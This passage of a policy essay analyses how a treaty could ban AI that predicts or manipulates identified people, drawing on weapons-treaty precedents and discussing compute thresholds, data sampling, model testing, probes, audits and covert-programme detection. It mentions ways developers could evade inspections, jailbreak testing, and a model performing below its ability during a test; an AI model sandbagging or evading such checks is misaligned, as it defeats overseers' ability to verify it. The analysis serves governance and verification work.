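The technique clause doesn't cover the president's model, because prediction isn't a technique for influencing anyone. It is also hard to apply to the therapy bot, which works on its user's weaknesses because she asked it to. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft AI Act for focusing on "subliminal" techniques. People differ in what they notice, and the same person notices less when tired or hungry. A legal standard based on the average person would therefore give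 the least protection to people who notice less than average, while a manipulative system can look for those people and for moments when a person is less alert.

Cohen would restrict AI that targets weaknesses it has inferred about an individual through profiling, and leave general sales tricks legal. The public can see and criticise a supermarket's layout, but not a message written for one person. The distinction is sensible, though it would permit messages chosen by testing them on other people.

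A purpose clause depends on evidence of what someone intended. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider gives in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so providers may try to avoid a ban by wording these carefully. The European Commission limits this problem by treating misuse of a system as a use that the ban can cover. An employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the seller's contract forbade it.

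### General-purpose models

Leading language models can both predict and persuade, although nobody built them specifically for either. The Stanford twins, each an ordinary model given an interview transcript, beat demographic predictions by 9 percentage points. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B moved people's opinions by about 6 points without special training. Both results exceed the limits in the illustrative capability clause. Raising the persuasion limit to 12 points would exempt Llama but not the AI that debated the experts, which moved opinions by about 13 points.

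Drafters might resort to a *compute threshold*, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It would be easy to write but poorly suited to this subject, because the later stages of training can affect persuasiveness more than computing power does.

A more promising rule would prohibit developers from deliberately making a system better at predicting or persuading people than the general-purpose model it started from. It would cover the version of Llama that researchers made more persuasive, and Simile's fine-tuning on behavioural experiments. General-purpose chatbots would stay legal, but next year's ordinary chatbot might persuade people better than this year's prohibited system without anyone breaking the rule.

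Requiring reasonable precautions, as the EU does for AI-made intimate images, would work well for a company that runs its own model. It would work less well if the company published the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards.

### The general purpose criterion

Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and water companies use it to kill germs, so a treaty could hardly ban the chemical itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention solves this with the *general purpose criterion*. It counts toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, some military uses and law enforcement.

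A government may therefore hold a toxic chemical only for a permitted purpose, and only in a type and amount that fit that purpose. A water company can justify holding several tonnes of chlorine, but a tonne of nerve agent is more than a research laboratory needs. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but only to guide verification, so the ban covers a newly invented poison even if it isn't on the list.

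The older Biological Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Its members may never hold germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, protection or other peaceful purposes. Unlike the chemical treaty's rule, this one doesn't mention law enforcement, and it depends on whether a justification exists rather than on what the holder intends.

An AI version might read as follows (again, only as an illustration):

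> Each party undertakes never to develop, hold or use AI to predict or influence identified people, except for permitted purposes, and then only where the people covered, the data about them and the scale of use fit those purposes.

This clause would ban such systems by default and allow only those with a listed purpose. CVS's twins would be legal because medicine is on the list, while the political bot would be illegal unless the drafters added campaigning. The clause would also cover methods not yet invented, which Skladany's list of subjects can't. But governments would have to agree on every permitted purpose, and a platform might describe its feed as education to qualify.

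The bigger problem is that "types and quantities" has no obvious equivalent for software. The amount of a chemical is evidence of what its owner plans to do with it, since a tonne of nerve agent is far more than an experiment requires. The number of copies of a language model is poor evidence, because one copy can remind a patient to take her tablets or write to forty million voters, and it can be copied for almost nothing. The type of software is not much better, since Costello and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o to weaken conspiracy beliefs and to strengthen them, changing only its instructions.

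The type of data a company holds may reveal more than the amount. A pharmacy has a business reason to hold millions of responses about health, but if CVS also held its customers' views on immigration, an inspector could reasonably ask why. The amount is weaker evidence because the Stanford twins stayed nearly as accurate with most of each interview deleted. The military model needs records on just one person, so no sensible limit on quantity would cover it.

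The chemical treaty also shows how a purpose exemption can leave a ban's scope unsettled for years. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a drug related to fentanyl, which acts on the brain, and more than a hundred hostages died. The treaty permitted the use of chemicals for law enforcement. Nineteen years passed before its members decided, in the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), that spraying such drugs was inconsistent with the treaty. The document listed 52 countries as co-sponsors, and the decision passed by 85 votes to 10.

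Russia voted against the decision. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia's envoy complained that it didn't name the forbidden chemicals, although about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. The objection is weakened by the decision's narrow scope, since it restricts one way of using the drugs for one purpose and leaves medical use alone. But members narrowed the exemption only 24 years after the treaty took effect. A national security exemption in an AI treaty could cause a lot of trouble if narrowing it took as long.

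### Bans defined by outcome

Under the effect clause, a developer can't be sure whether releasing a chatbot would break the law, because nobody can be sure beforehand whether it will seriously harm its users. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernandez, 2025), a LessWrong post by the corporate lawyer Katalina Hernandez, makes a similar objection to proposals for banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. It criticises definitions such as "whatever AI could lead to human extinction". A law that defines the offence by its outcome can be enforced only after the damage is done, and nobody would be left to enforce it after extinction.

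She also expected companies to exploit vague wording, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of the tax a law was meant to collect. If the penalty is a fine, they may simply pay it. She wanted drafters to prohibit specific precursors, meaning the capabilities that make a disaster possible, and to hold developers liable regardless of intent. Under European data protection law, regulators can similarly penalise a company for poor security before anyone steals the data.

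Her models were nuclear limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These are less helpful than they look, because the plutonium and uranium figures are benchmarks for inspectors, not amounts a country may legally turn into a bomb, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, doesn't define a nuclear weapon.

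One commenter replied that most proposals for an AGI ban already limit computing power or chips, and Hernandez accepted that her claim had been too broad. Another thought lawmakers should start with a definition that is too wide and narrow it as they learn more, since waiting for a perfect one leaves less time to use it. A third suggested banning everything except systems that are verifiably incapable of being dangerous, such as a model trained only on protein structures. The objection to this was that a similar rule would classify a glass of tap water as a nuclear weapon. Applied to AI that models people, the rule would allow the protein model but ban every useful language model.

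Precise rules can also miss what they are meant to ban. One commenter argued that the American ban on assault weapons regulated how guns looked and left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Skladany's list might fail in the same way by removing the textbooks but not the skill. A commenter in Tokyo preferred deliberately vague rules, because Japan's tax authority punishes companies that break the spirit of a rule and publishes answers to their lawyers' questions. Vague rules require an authority that everyone trusts to interpret them, which rival states rarely have.

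Manipulation also differs from extinction because people survive it, so courts can punish a company for cheating its customers and the next company learns from the judgment. A manipulated election is harder to put right, so Hernandez's objection is stronger there. The AI Act partly addresses the objection by also covering likely harm. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the factors regulators should consider under the Commission's guidelines include how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people are. A careful company could estimate most of these in advance, though the Google DeepMind trials found different effects in India and Britain.

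An influence ban could also target a precursor. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the replies most likely to change someone's mind, a step that a law could describe and a developer couldn't take by accident. A treaty could prohibit anyone without a licence from training AI on measured changes in people's political beliefs. Researchers who study debunking would need a licence, and the rule wouldn't cover a campaign that told an ordinary chatbot to be persuasive.

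### Exemptions

Research is the hardest exemption to define in a modelling ban because building the model is the offence. The AI Act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of developers testing techniques that Article 5 would forbid in a consumer product. This exclusion is reasonable for an influence ban, since nobody outside the laboratory has yet received a message, but under a modelling ban it would let a company build models of a million people as a prototype. A narrower exemption could require volunteers, a fixed end date and deletion of the models afterwards.

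For medicine, Cohen offers a better test than whether the product is medical. People should be free to use AI that changes their behaviour towards a goal they chose themselves, such as drinking less, if they know which techniques it uses and expressly agree to them. The provider could use what it learns only for that goal. A therapy bot would pass this test, but it would fail if its owner used a patient's anxieties to sell her insurance. CVS's reminders fit the test less well, because most of the people who agreed to supply data for the twins are not the patients who receive the messages.

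Consent could also serve as a general exemption. It would exempt Simile's modeling of paid volunteers but not a government's secret modeling of people. Wiggin, another law firm, notes that consent already helps to distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation under the Commission's guidelines. But people agree to privacy notices without reading them, and Cohen points out that a model can use data about similar people to infer things about someone who refused. She would make opting in slightly inconvenient so that users stop and think. The inconvenience wouldn't help people whose employer or government asks for their consent.

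A treaty would probably also exempt personal use. The AI Act's duties don't apply to individuals using AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, so they would probably not cover someone who models a neighbour out of curiosity.

Governments will care most about defence. The AI Act excludes military and national security systems only if they are used solely for those purposes. If a company sells the same system to the police, it must comply with the Act, but the Act still doesn't cover an intelligence agency's use of that system for national security. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. It allows military uses of toxic chemicals only if they don't rely on poisoning people as a method of warfare, and it separately allows work on protection against chemical weapons.

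An AI treaty with the same structure could permit armies to model their own soldiers' fatigue and to detect foreign influence campaigns, but not to manipulate another country's civilians. Deceiving enemy commanders is an ordinary part of war, so states are unlikely to accept a ban on all military manipulation. The model of the president is harder to regulate. A rival government might use it to learn that she would back down if she could do so without embarrassment, which could prevent a war, or to find a lie that would make her start one. A defence exemption that permits the first use would leave the model available for the second.

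### Wording for each position

Supporters of a modelling ban would do best to combine the general purpose criterion with a short list of permitted purposes. Their clause should prohibit assembling data about an identified person in order to predict that person's choices with AI. This would cover pasting a person's transcript into a chatbot for that purpose, as well as training a digital twin, but would leave the chatbot itself legal. With permitted purposes, the ban would no longer apply "whatever the purpose", but without them it would outlaw credit scoring and much of medicine.

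A ban on influence needs to define the prohibited systems by technique, because purpose is easy to disguise and harm to voters is hard to prove. Between states, the ban could be as narrow as a promise not to use AI to pose as another country's citizens or send them fabricated evidence, whether or not this caused harm. Of the six systems, this would restrict only the political bot, and only when a foreign government ran it deceptively, so honest mass persuasion by AI would remain legal.

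Opponents of a treaty have good reason to prefer the effect definition in national law. A domestic court can decide what "significant harm" means case by case, and a legislature can correct the court. But two governments that disagree about the same words may not have a court they both accept.

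## Monitoring declared laboratories, data and models

Suppose the United States joined a treaty that banned AI models of identified people except for medicine and a few other purposes. CVS could keep its digital twins, but they would become a *declared activity*, meaning work that a state has reported to the treaty body and opened to inspection. Inspectors would have to confirm that CVS used the twins only to test health messages and had not, for example, queried them about elections.

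The most detailed plans for inspecting AI are meant to catch a state secretly training an extremely powerful model. Such training takes thousands of expensive chips, so the plans rely mostly on monitoring chips. But modelling a person takes very little computing power, so inspectors would have to rely more on checking data, testing finished models and auditing their effects on people.

### Watching the chips

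*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Security features inside AI chips could log what the chips do. Network taps could copy the data sent between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the owner's declarations. Sensors could measure power use, which should match the declared work. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

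The verification layers that depend on people could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make much more progress. They limit their plan to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that inspectors don't intrude on smaller projects.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how inspectors could account for a data centre's work. The owner would keep a register of every job its chips run. Inspectors would repeat some of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to check that the register is accurate. If they could account for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would remain for a forbidden training run.

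Accounting for chip-hours works much better against large models than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 72,000 are far too few to train a leading language model. But fine-tuning Centaur, the model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, took only about 120 chip-hours, so the remaining hours would be enough to fine-tune 600 such models.

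Better sensors wouldn't solve this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers checking an owner's declarations against the electric current a chip draws, and lists recordings of training disguised as ordinary use of a model. Such checks could expose a secret training run, but are unlikely to show whether the run used people's choices or chemistry papers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what an AI cluster computes, but explicitly leaves open whether the declared work complies with the rules, which is most of the problem for a ban on modelling people.

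In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They are less hopeful about small models. Once a large model is public, people can modify it on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars, without the buildings, electricity use and spending that reveal a large project.

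### Centaur and the compute thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, has published a full draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to show inspectors all the code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

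Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur in approximately five days on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that can do at most about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chip averaged 40 percent of its maximum speed, which is typical of training, the total was roughly

5 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^19 operations

Estimating from the amount of text gives a similar answer. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that a typical participant's record in Centaur's data is about 4,200 tokens long. Multiplying that by 54,000 participants, 70 billion parameters and four operations per parameter per token gives about 6 × 10^19 operations.

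The table compares this with the draft's thresholds and with an older one from Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of Centaur's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation begins (Miotti) | 10^21 | 20 |
| Monitoring begins (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 | 200 |
| Ban on further training of existing models (Scher and colleagues) | 10^23 | 2,000 |
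| Ban on any training (both drafts) | 10^24 | 20,000 |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the 40 percent figure. An H100, a faster Nvidia chip, could do at most 4.3 × 10^20 operations in five days, and the threshold for monitoring is still 23 times higher. Scher and colleagues would also ban unmonitored clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster at that limit cost about $500,000 in 2025 and could repeat Centaur's fine-tuning in about two and a half hours.

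Later models need even less computing power. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, and none took more than 49 hours on one A100. With suitable settings, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their copy of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. Larger models still did clearly better on experiments unlike those in the training data, and an influence system that tries out new messages would need that ability. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model of individual decision-making across different psychological tasks, trained and tested entirely on one machine with eight chips.

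Centaur's base model, Llama 3.1, took far more computation to train. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the draft's limit. The draft would therefore stop anyone from training another Llama 3.1 of that size, but Meta has already published the original, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it.

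The Stanford twins needed no training because the researchers gave an existing model each person's interview. The draft treaty's definition of training methods excludes prompting, so adding a clause would not turn the treaty into a ban on modelling individual minds. The exclusion isn't a flaw in a treaty against superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues deliberately allowed safe, specialised AI.

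Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^19 would cover Centaur, but a single H100 would reach that limit in about a day and a half. Inspectors would have to approve student projects, medical image software and much other work unrelated to predicting people. Developers could also stay below the threshold by splitting a training run between cloud companies, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. Or they could move some of the work to gaming computers, whose chips *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out of its analysis of treaty enforcement.

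Monitoring chips could still help against modelling on a national scale. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to process a 10,000-token file on one person. An H100 can do that in about four seconds. Processing files on 100 million citizens would take the largest unmonitored cluster more than eight months, so a government that wanted to finish sooner would need a data centre. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the same cluster would finish in a month.

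### Checking training data

Skladany's datarails would forbid training AI on behavioural economics and neuroscience research. To enforce them, Skladany would require AI companies to verify that they had left this research out, document how they did so, and disclose a random sample of their training data.

Documentation is cheap and requires companies to disclose few secrets. It can expose carelessness, such as a company's failure to check a collection of scanned textbooks, but it won't expose a competent liar. If a company's statement is false, prosecutors have something definite to charge.

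A random sample is better evidence, but its value depends on how common the forbidden material is. If a fraction p of the documents is forbidden and inspectors read n of them, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one document in 1,000 is forbidden, inspectors who read a random sample of 3,000 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one forbidden document. If one in a million is forbidden, they need to read 3 million for the same chance. Sampling could therefore catch a company that trained on a library of psychology journals, but would almost certainly miss one person's interview in a collection of a billion documents.

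A dishonest company could also take the sample from a cleaned copy of its data. Harack and colleagues describe a way to prevent this. Before training, the company gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but changing the data would change the string, so inspectors can later check that the company is showing them the same files. Inspectors also need a "proof of training", evidence that those files and the declared method produced the finished model. They can get it by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results, allowing for small differences between chips.

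Repeating all of a leading language model's training would cost as much as the original training, while repeating Centaur's would take one chip five days. Small models are therefore easy to check once somebody declares them, although they are hard to find.

Inspectors could also use software to search all of the data. Cost is no obstacle, since the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues did was cheap. Secrecy is a harder problem, because companies regard their training data as one of their main advantages. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) recommends confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that lets inspectors run agreed software on a company's data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange, with each side keeping its own data private. Harack thinks the technology is good enough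 for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

The inspectors may also need to keep secrets, such as which words the software looks for. A developer that knows these words can rewrite a chapter on loss aversion without using the term.

A search for textbooks would suit datarails, but a similar search for identified people would not work for a modelling ban. Ordinary web text is full of them, in biographies, court reports and old blog posts, so every general-purpose model would fail.

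### Checking records about people

Inspectors enforcing a modelling ban would do better to look for large databases that join several kinds of information about each person. The databases most useful for influencing people also record the messages each person received and what that person did next. A company could register such databases and state what each is for, and inspectors could check whether the contents fit the company's business.

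*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates a similar check, comparing a chip buyer's declared use with its line of business, as relatively established and not invasive. Checking databases would be more invasive, because someone has to look at what is in them. The check would also miss companies that could plausibly justify holding most of the records a manipulator would want, such as a large online shop or a social media company.

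Access logs record who opened which files, when, and with what program. A pharmacist might open a few dozen patients' files in a day. A program that copies 400,000 files in one night may be building a model, and an inspector can ask to see it. The logs would also reveal an employee who repeatedly opened one politician's file. They don't track a copy after it leaves the database, and they don't exist for data a company bought from abroad or collected before the treaty.

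Inspectors also couldn't rely on finding a very large dataset. Oh and Gobet also trained models on parts of Centaur's data. Their largest model kept about two-thirds of its improvement from fine-tuning with only one-sixteenth of the participants' choices, although the smaller set still covered all 160 experiments. A limit on database size would have to be very low to prevent useful predictions.

Monitoring threatens privacy, which is awkward for a treaty meant to protect people's minds. A register of the world's most revealing databases would show thieves and intelligence services where to look. Access logs are also sensitive, since they can reveal that an official is seeing a psychiatrist or that police are interested in a journalist. Inspectors should therefore see only counts and warnings by default, such as "one program copied 400,000 records", and open individual files only when they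 have a specific suspicion. This would protect patients reasonably well but miss some violations, because the warnings could cover only patterns that somebody had anticipated.

### Testing models

Inspectors can test what a declared model can do without relying on its owner's account of its training. To test how well it predicts individuals, they could ask volunteers a long set of questions, give the model some of each person's answers and have it predict the rest. They could then run the same test on the general-purpose model from which the developer started. If the new model did much better, someone had probably trained it to predict people, and a treaty could forbid such training. This test would flag Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments.

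The test would miss a company that changed nothing in the model but had much better data than the inspectors did. It needs only volunteers' data, so it would intrude little on other people's privacy. The company would have to give inspectors access to the model, but not necessarily to its parameters.

Persuasion tests are similar but need more people. Inspectors would randomly assign some volunteers to a conversation in which the model argues for a position, and others to one on an unrelated topic. Suppose the treaty forbids training that adds 5 points out of 100 to a model's persuasive effect. If people's final answers vary by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the model, measuring one model's effect to within 1 point takes about 3,200 people in each group. Inspectors would need another 3,200 people to test the original model. They could afford this for a few leading models but not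 for every version of every product.

The result may not apply to other topics or other countries, as the Google DeepMind trials showed. Inspectors would also have to pick topics without telling the developer. Harack warns that a developer who knows the tests in detail can prepare a model to pass them and still defeat their purpose. Even with secret topics, a model may perform below its ability during a test.

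Skladany suggests that governments try to "jailbreak" AI models (trick them past their safeguards) to see whether they contain any behavioural economics or neuroscience. He would also pay bounties to outside hackers who succeed. These measures are attractive because the government pays only for successes, and testers don't need to see the company's secrets. They would work well on a chatbot that could recite the design and results of an obscure experiment on loss aversion, provided the testers first cut off its internet access.

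Jailbreak tests would reveal much less about manipulation. Harack and colleagues recommend testing for abilities that a model could have learned only from forbidden data. Recalling an obscure experiment may be such an ability, but knowing which sales pitches work is not, because a model can also learn that from advertisements. A model could therefore pass every jailbreak test and still be good at exploiting people. Outside hackers also can't test models they can't access, including any that a bank, a campaign or an army keeps for itself.

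A more basic problem limits what testing can do for an influence ban. Harack and colleagues point out that rules on how to create a model can't make it behave differently in different contexts if it can't distinguish between them. Their example is computer security, where the same request might come from someone protecting a network or someone attacking it. Persuasion has the same problem, since a charity and a swindler could both ask a model for a moving letter from a worried daughter.

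### Reading what a model has inferred

A chatbot may infer that its user is lonely without mentioning it. A *probe* is a small program meant to detect this from the numbers inside the running model. To build one, researchers give the model conversations with people who have filled in a questionnaire about loneliness, record the internal numbers, and train the probe to predict each person's score from them. If the probe also predicts new people's scores well, the model's internal numbers contain information about loneliness.

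*Cross-Centaur* used probes of this kind to look for people's behavioural tendencies inside the model. Inspectors could use them to compare a sales chatbot with the general-purpose model it came from. If the chatbot had clear information about which users were sleepless or short of money and the original model did not, the chatbot's developer would need to explain why.

A probe finds only what its designers thought to look for. It might detect loneliness but miss that someone spends recklessly after arguing with their sister. Finding the information doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test that, researchers would have to change the numbers that represent it inside the model and see whether the chatbot's replies change. A good therapy bot should detect that its user is anxious, so a finding that could be evidence of a violation in another product may only show that the bot works well.

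Inspectors from rival states would also need to agree on what a probe had shown. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors could distinguish missile types by measuring neutrons. Methods for interpreting an AI model's internals don't yet give evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

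Probes put trade secrets at risk because they need access to a model's internal workings, which companies guard more closely than almost anything else. They could also seriously harm privacy. A probe that reads a chatbot's guesses about its users is itself a way of predicting what those users are like, and a government that ran one on real conversations could use it to find lonely people or dissidents. Inspectors should therefore use probes only on conversations with volunteers.

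### Auditing what reaches people

An influence ban mostly concerns what AI systems do after release, so inspectors should spend most of their effort on released systems. They could open test accounts, as journalists do when they investigate discrimination. Suppose inspectors suspect that a lender sends offers to customers who are too tired to think clearly. They create 2,000 accounts that are identical except that half, chosen at random, show signs of sleeplessness. If 14 percent of the sleepless accounts get a loan offer at night, compared with 10 percent of the others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The inspectors can run this test without seeing the lender's software or any real customer's data.

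But new accounts don't have years of history, so they may not trigger the most personal tactics. A company could also withhold those tactics from accounts it suspects belong to inspectors, much as Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

A randomised audit of real users is harder to evade. Inspectors could choose 100,000 users at random, have the platform switch off personalisation for them for a month, and compare them with 100,000 others. Groups that large would let inspectors reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 percentage points in something that half of users normally do, such as opening the app before breakfast. The comparison would reveal steering even if nobody at the company intended it, including steering that happens because a feed's predictions are self-fulfilling.

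The audit would show that the system changed people's behaviour, but not whether the change was bad. A feed that helps people find evening classes they enjoy would also change their behaviour. The audit would miss a campaign aimed at one judge, because averaging would hide the change in that judge's behaviour. The platform would also have to share data on what people did, though it could send inspectors only the totals for each group.

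Somebody has to read a message to decide whether it is manipulative. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. A treaty could extend this to chatbot companies and let researchers from several countries examine a random sample of conversations. They might find a chatbot that invents deadlines or discourages users from consulting their doctors. Manipulation over several months would be harder to spot, because the researchers would have to read all of one person's conversations. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and removing their names does little to protect their privacy when the text describes their marriage, job and town. Asking users for permission would be fairer, but those who agree may not be representative.

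Simile poses a different problem, because the patients who receive CVS's reminders never talk to a twin. An audit of those reminders might find only honest, well-written messages. Inspectors would need to see the questions customers ask the twins to learn what they use them for. A log with thousands of questions about how to frighten elderly voters would be excellent evidence. But Simile's customers also use its product to rehearse earnings calls and model lawsuits, so the same log would contain information very valuable to a rival or a stock trader. Automatic searches for political or medical questions could reduce how much inspectors read, but would miss disguised questions.

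All these audits also depend on the operator admitting that it runs the system. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) gives an example agreement that would let developers use only AI systems on an approved list, even inside their own organisations. A hospital could accept this rule, but a government with a model of a rival's president could hardly declare it, because the declaration would warn the president.

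## Detecting covert development

Inspectors could check CVS's digital twins because CVS would have reported them. A government that secretly modelled a rival's president, or built a system to influence a foreign election, would report nothing, and it could do the work in an ordinary office with a few rented chips. Members of both the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors carry out hundreds of inspections a year, have cheated on a large scale by hiding weapons programmes.

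### The record of the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and a year later created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed germ weapons. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) reports that the whole Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Many of Biopreparat's plants also made human and veterinary medicines, which gave the organisation an innocent reason to own fermenters.

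Western governments partly detected the Soviet programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk because nobody had replaced an air filter, and dozens of people downwind died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year American intelligence had reason to doubt this, mainly because a doctor had compared notes with colleagues and found that the patients' symptoms didn't fit that explanation. By the late 1980s analysts had linked at least seven military sites to the programme. But the CIA's own arms control chief thought these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility", and British and American officials assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. They learned otherwise in October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain.

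The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from the OPCW, the treaty's organisation, compare the declarations with what they find. *The CWC at 25*, a 2023 history of the treaty, reports 241 industrial inspections a year since 2014. The American Chemical Society explains that inspectors verify what a country has declared, so these cooperative visits don't help find a factory it has left out.

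Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters majority, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect, and there appear to be no reports of one since. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. A country that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

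Syria shows what routine inspections can miss. It joined the treaty in 2013, and by the following year inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. Yet *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes how President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW's director-general set up special teams to examine Syria's declarations and investigate attacks. The Stockholm-based peace institute SIPRI credits OPCW investigations with proving that Syria had broken the treaty, but they could not make Assad give up what he had hidden. Syria resumed destroying weapons only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. This work may stop because the OPCW is missing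 a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely due to unpaid US contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

Inspectors did uncover one hidden germ weapons programme, in Iraq. After the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors with far greater powers than either treaty provides. Iraq had about 500 people working on germ weapons and had prepared cover stories for its factories, including one about pesticides. By 1995 the inspectors had found enough evidence to force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. Smithson takes this as proof that biological inspections can work, but the inspectors needed four years, even in a country that had just lost a war.

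Covert development of AI that models or influences people is harder to detect than covert development of chemical or biological weapons. It is more like the biological case, because the same equipment serves legal and illegal work and the buildings look ordinary from outside. But it needs far less equipment. One Soviet bioweapons plant had ten fermenters, each four storeys high, whereas fine-tuning Centaur took a single chip. A leak from a weapons laboratory can also kill people nearby, which might expose the programme, while a leaked model of a president would cause no illness for inspectors to trace. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing whether to add verification. They had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*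 (2026).

An influence system has to reach people to be of any use, and some of them may notice, whereas a country can keep a germ weapon in a bunker for years. This makes an influence ban easier to police than a modelling ban, because a model that only predicts can be used without contacting the people it models.

### Signals of hidden work

In 1988 Iraq bought 40 tons of growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria live on, from a British company. The Ministry of Health was the official buyer, but the shipment went to weapons scientists. The nearest equivalent for AI is personal data. If a research institute with no customers buys the location records of ten million foreigners, it should be asked to explain the purchase.

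Buying or stealing personal data is weak evidence of a covert program, because advertisers and banks buy such data every day and thieves steal it for ordinary fraud. Hackers took records from the US government's personnel office and the Starwood hotel chain in breaches disclosed in 2015 and 2018. American officials blamed China but could only guess why it wanted the records. A state may also not need to buy or steal data. It can copy public posts or use the tax and health records it already holds on its own citizens, much as Iraqi scientists learned to make growth medium for biological weapons from whey and cornstarch when they had trouble importing it.

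Recruitment is a weaker signal. A secret laboratory trying to steer people might hire psychologists and experts in running experiments, but ordinary businesses such as supermarkets hire them too. Recruits also may not know what they are joining. Most Soviet weapons scientists accepted what looked like normal jobs studying bacteria or viruses, and their superiors later told some of them, in stages, what the research was for.

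Scientists can also reveal a covert programme when they stop publishing. Serguei Popov, who had worked on Soviet germ weapons, noticed after he left that his former colleagues were publishing only a few "lousy, lousy papers", and concluded that the old secrecy was back. This method would work badly for AI companies, which already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, but it might work for universities. If a group that had published on persuasion for years stopped publishing and its members moved to an institute with no products, that would be worth investigating.

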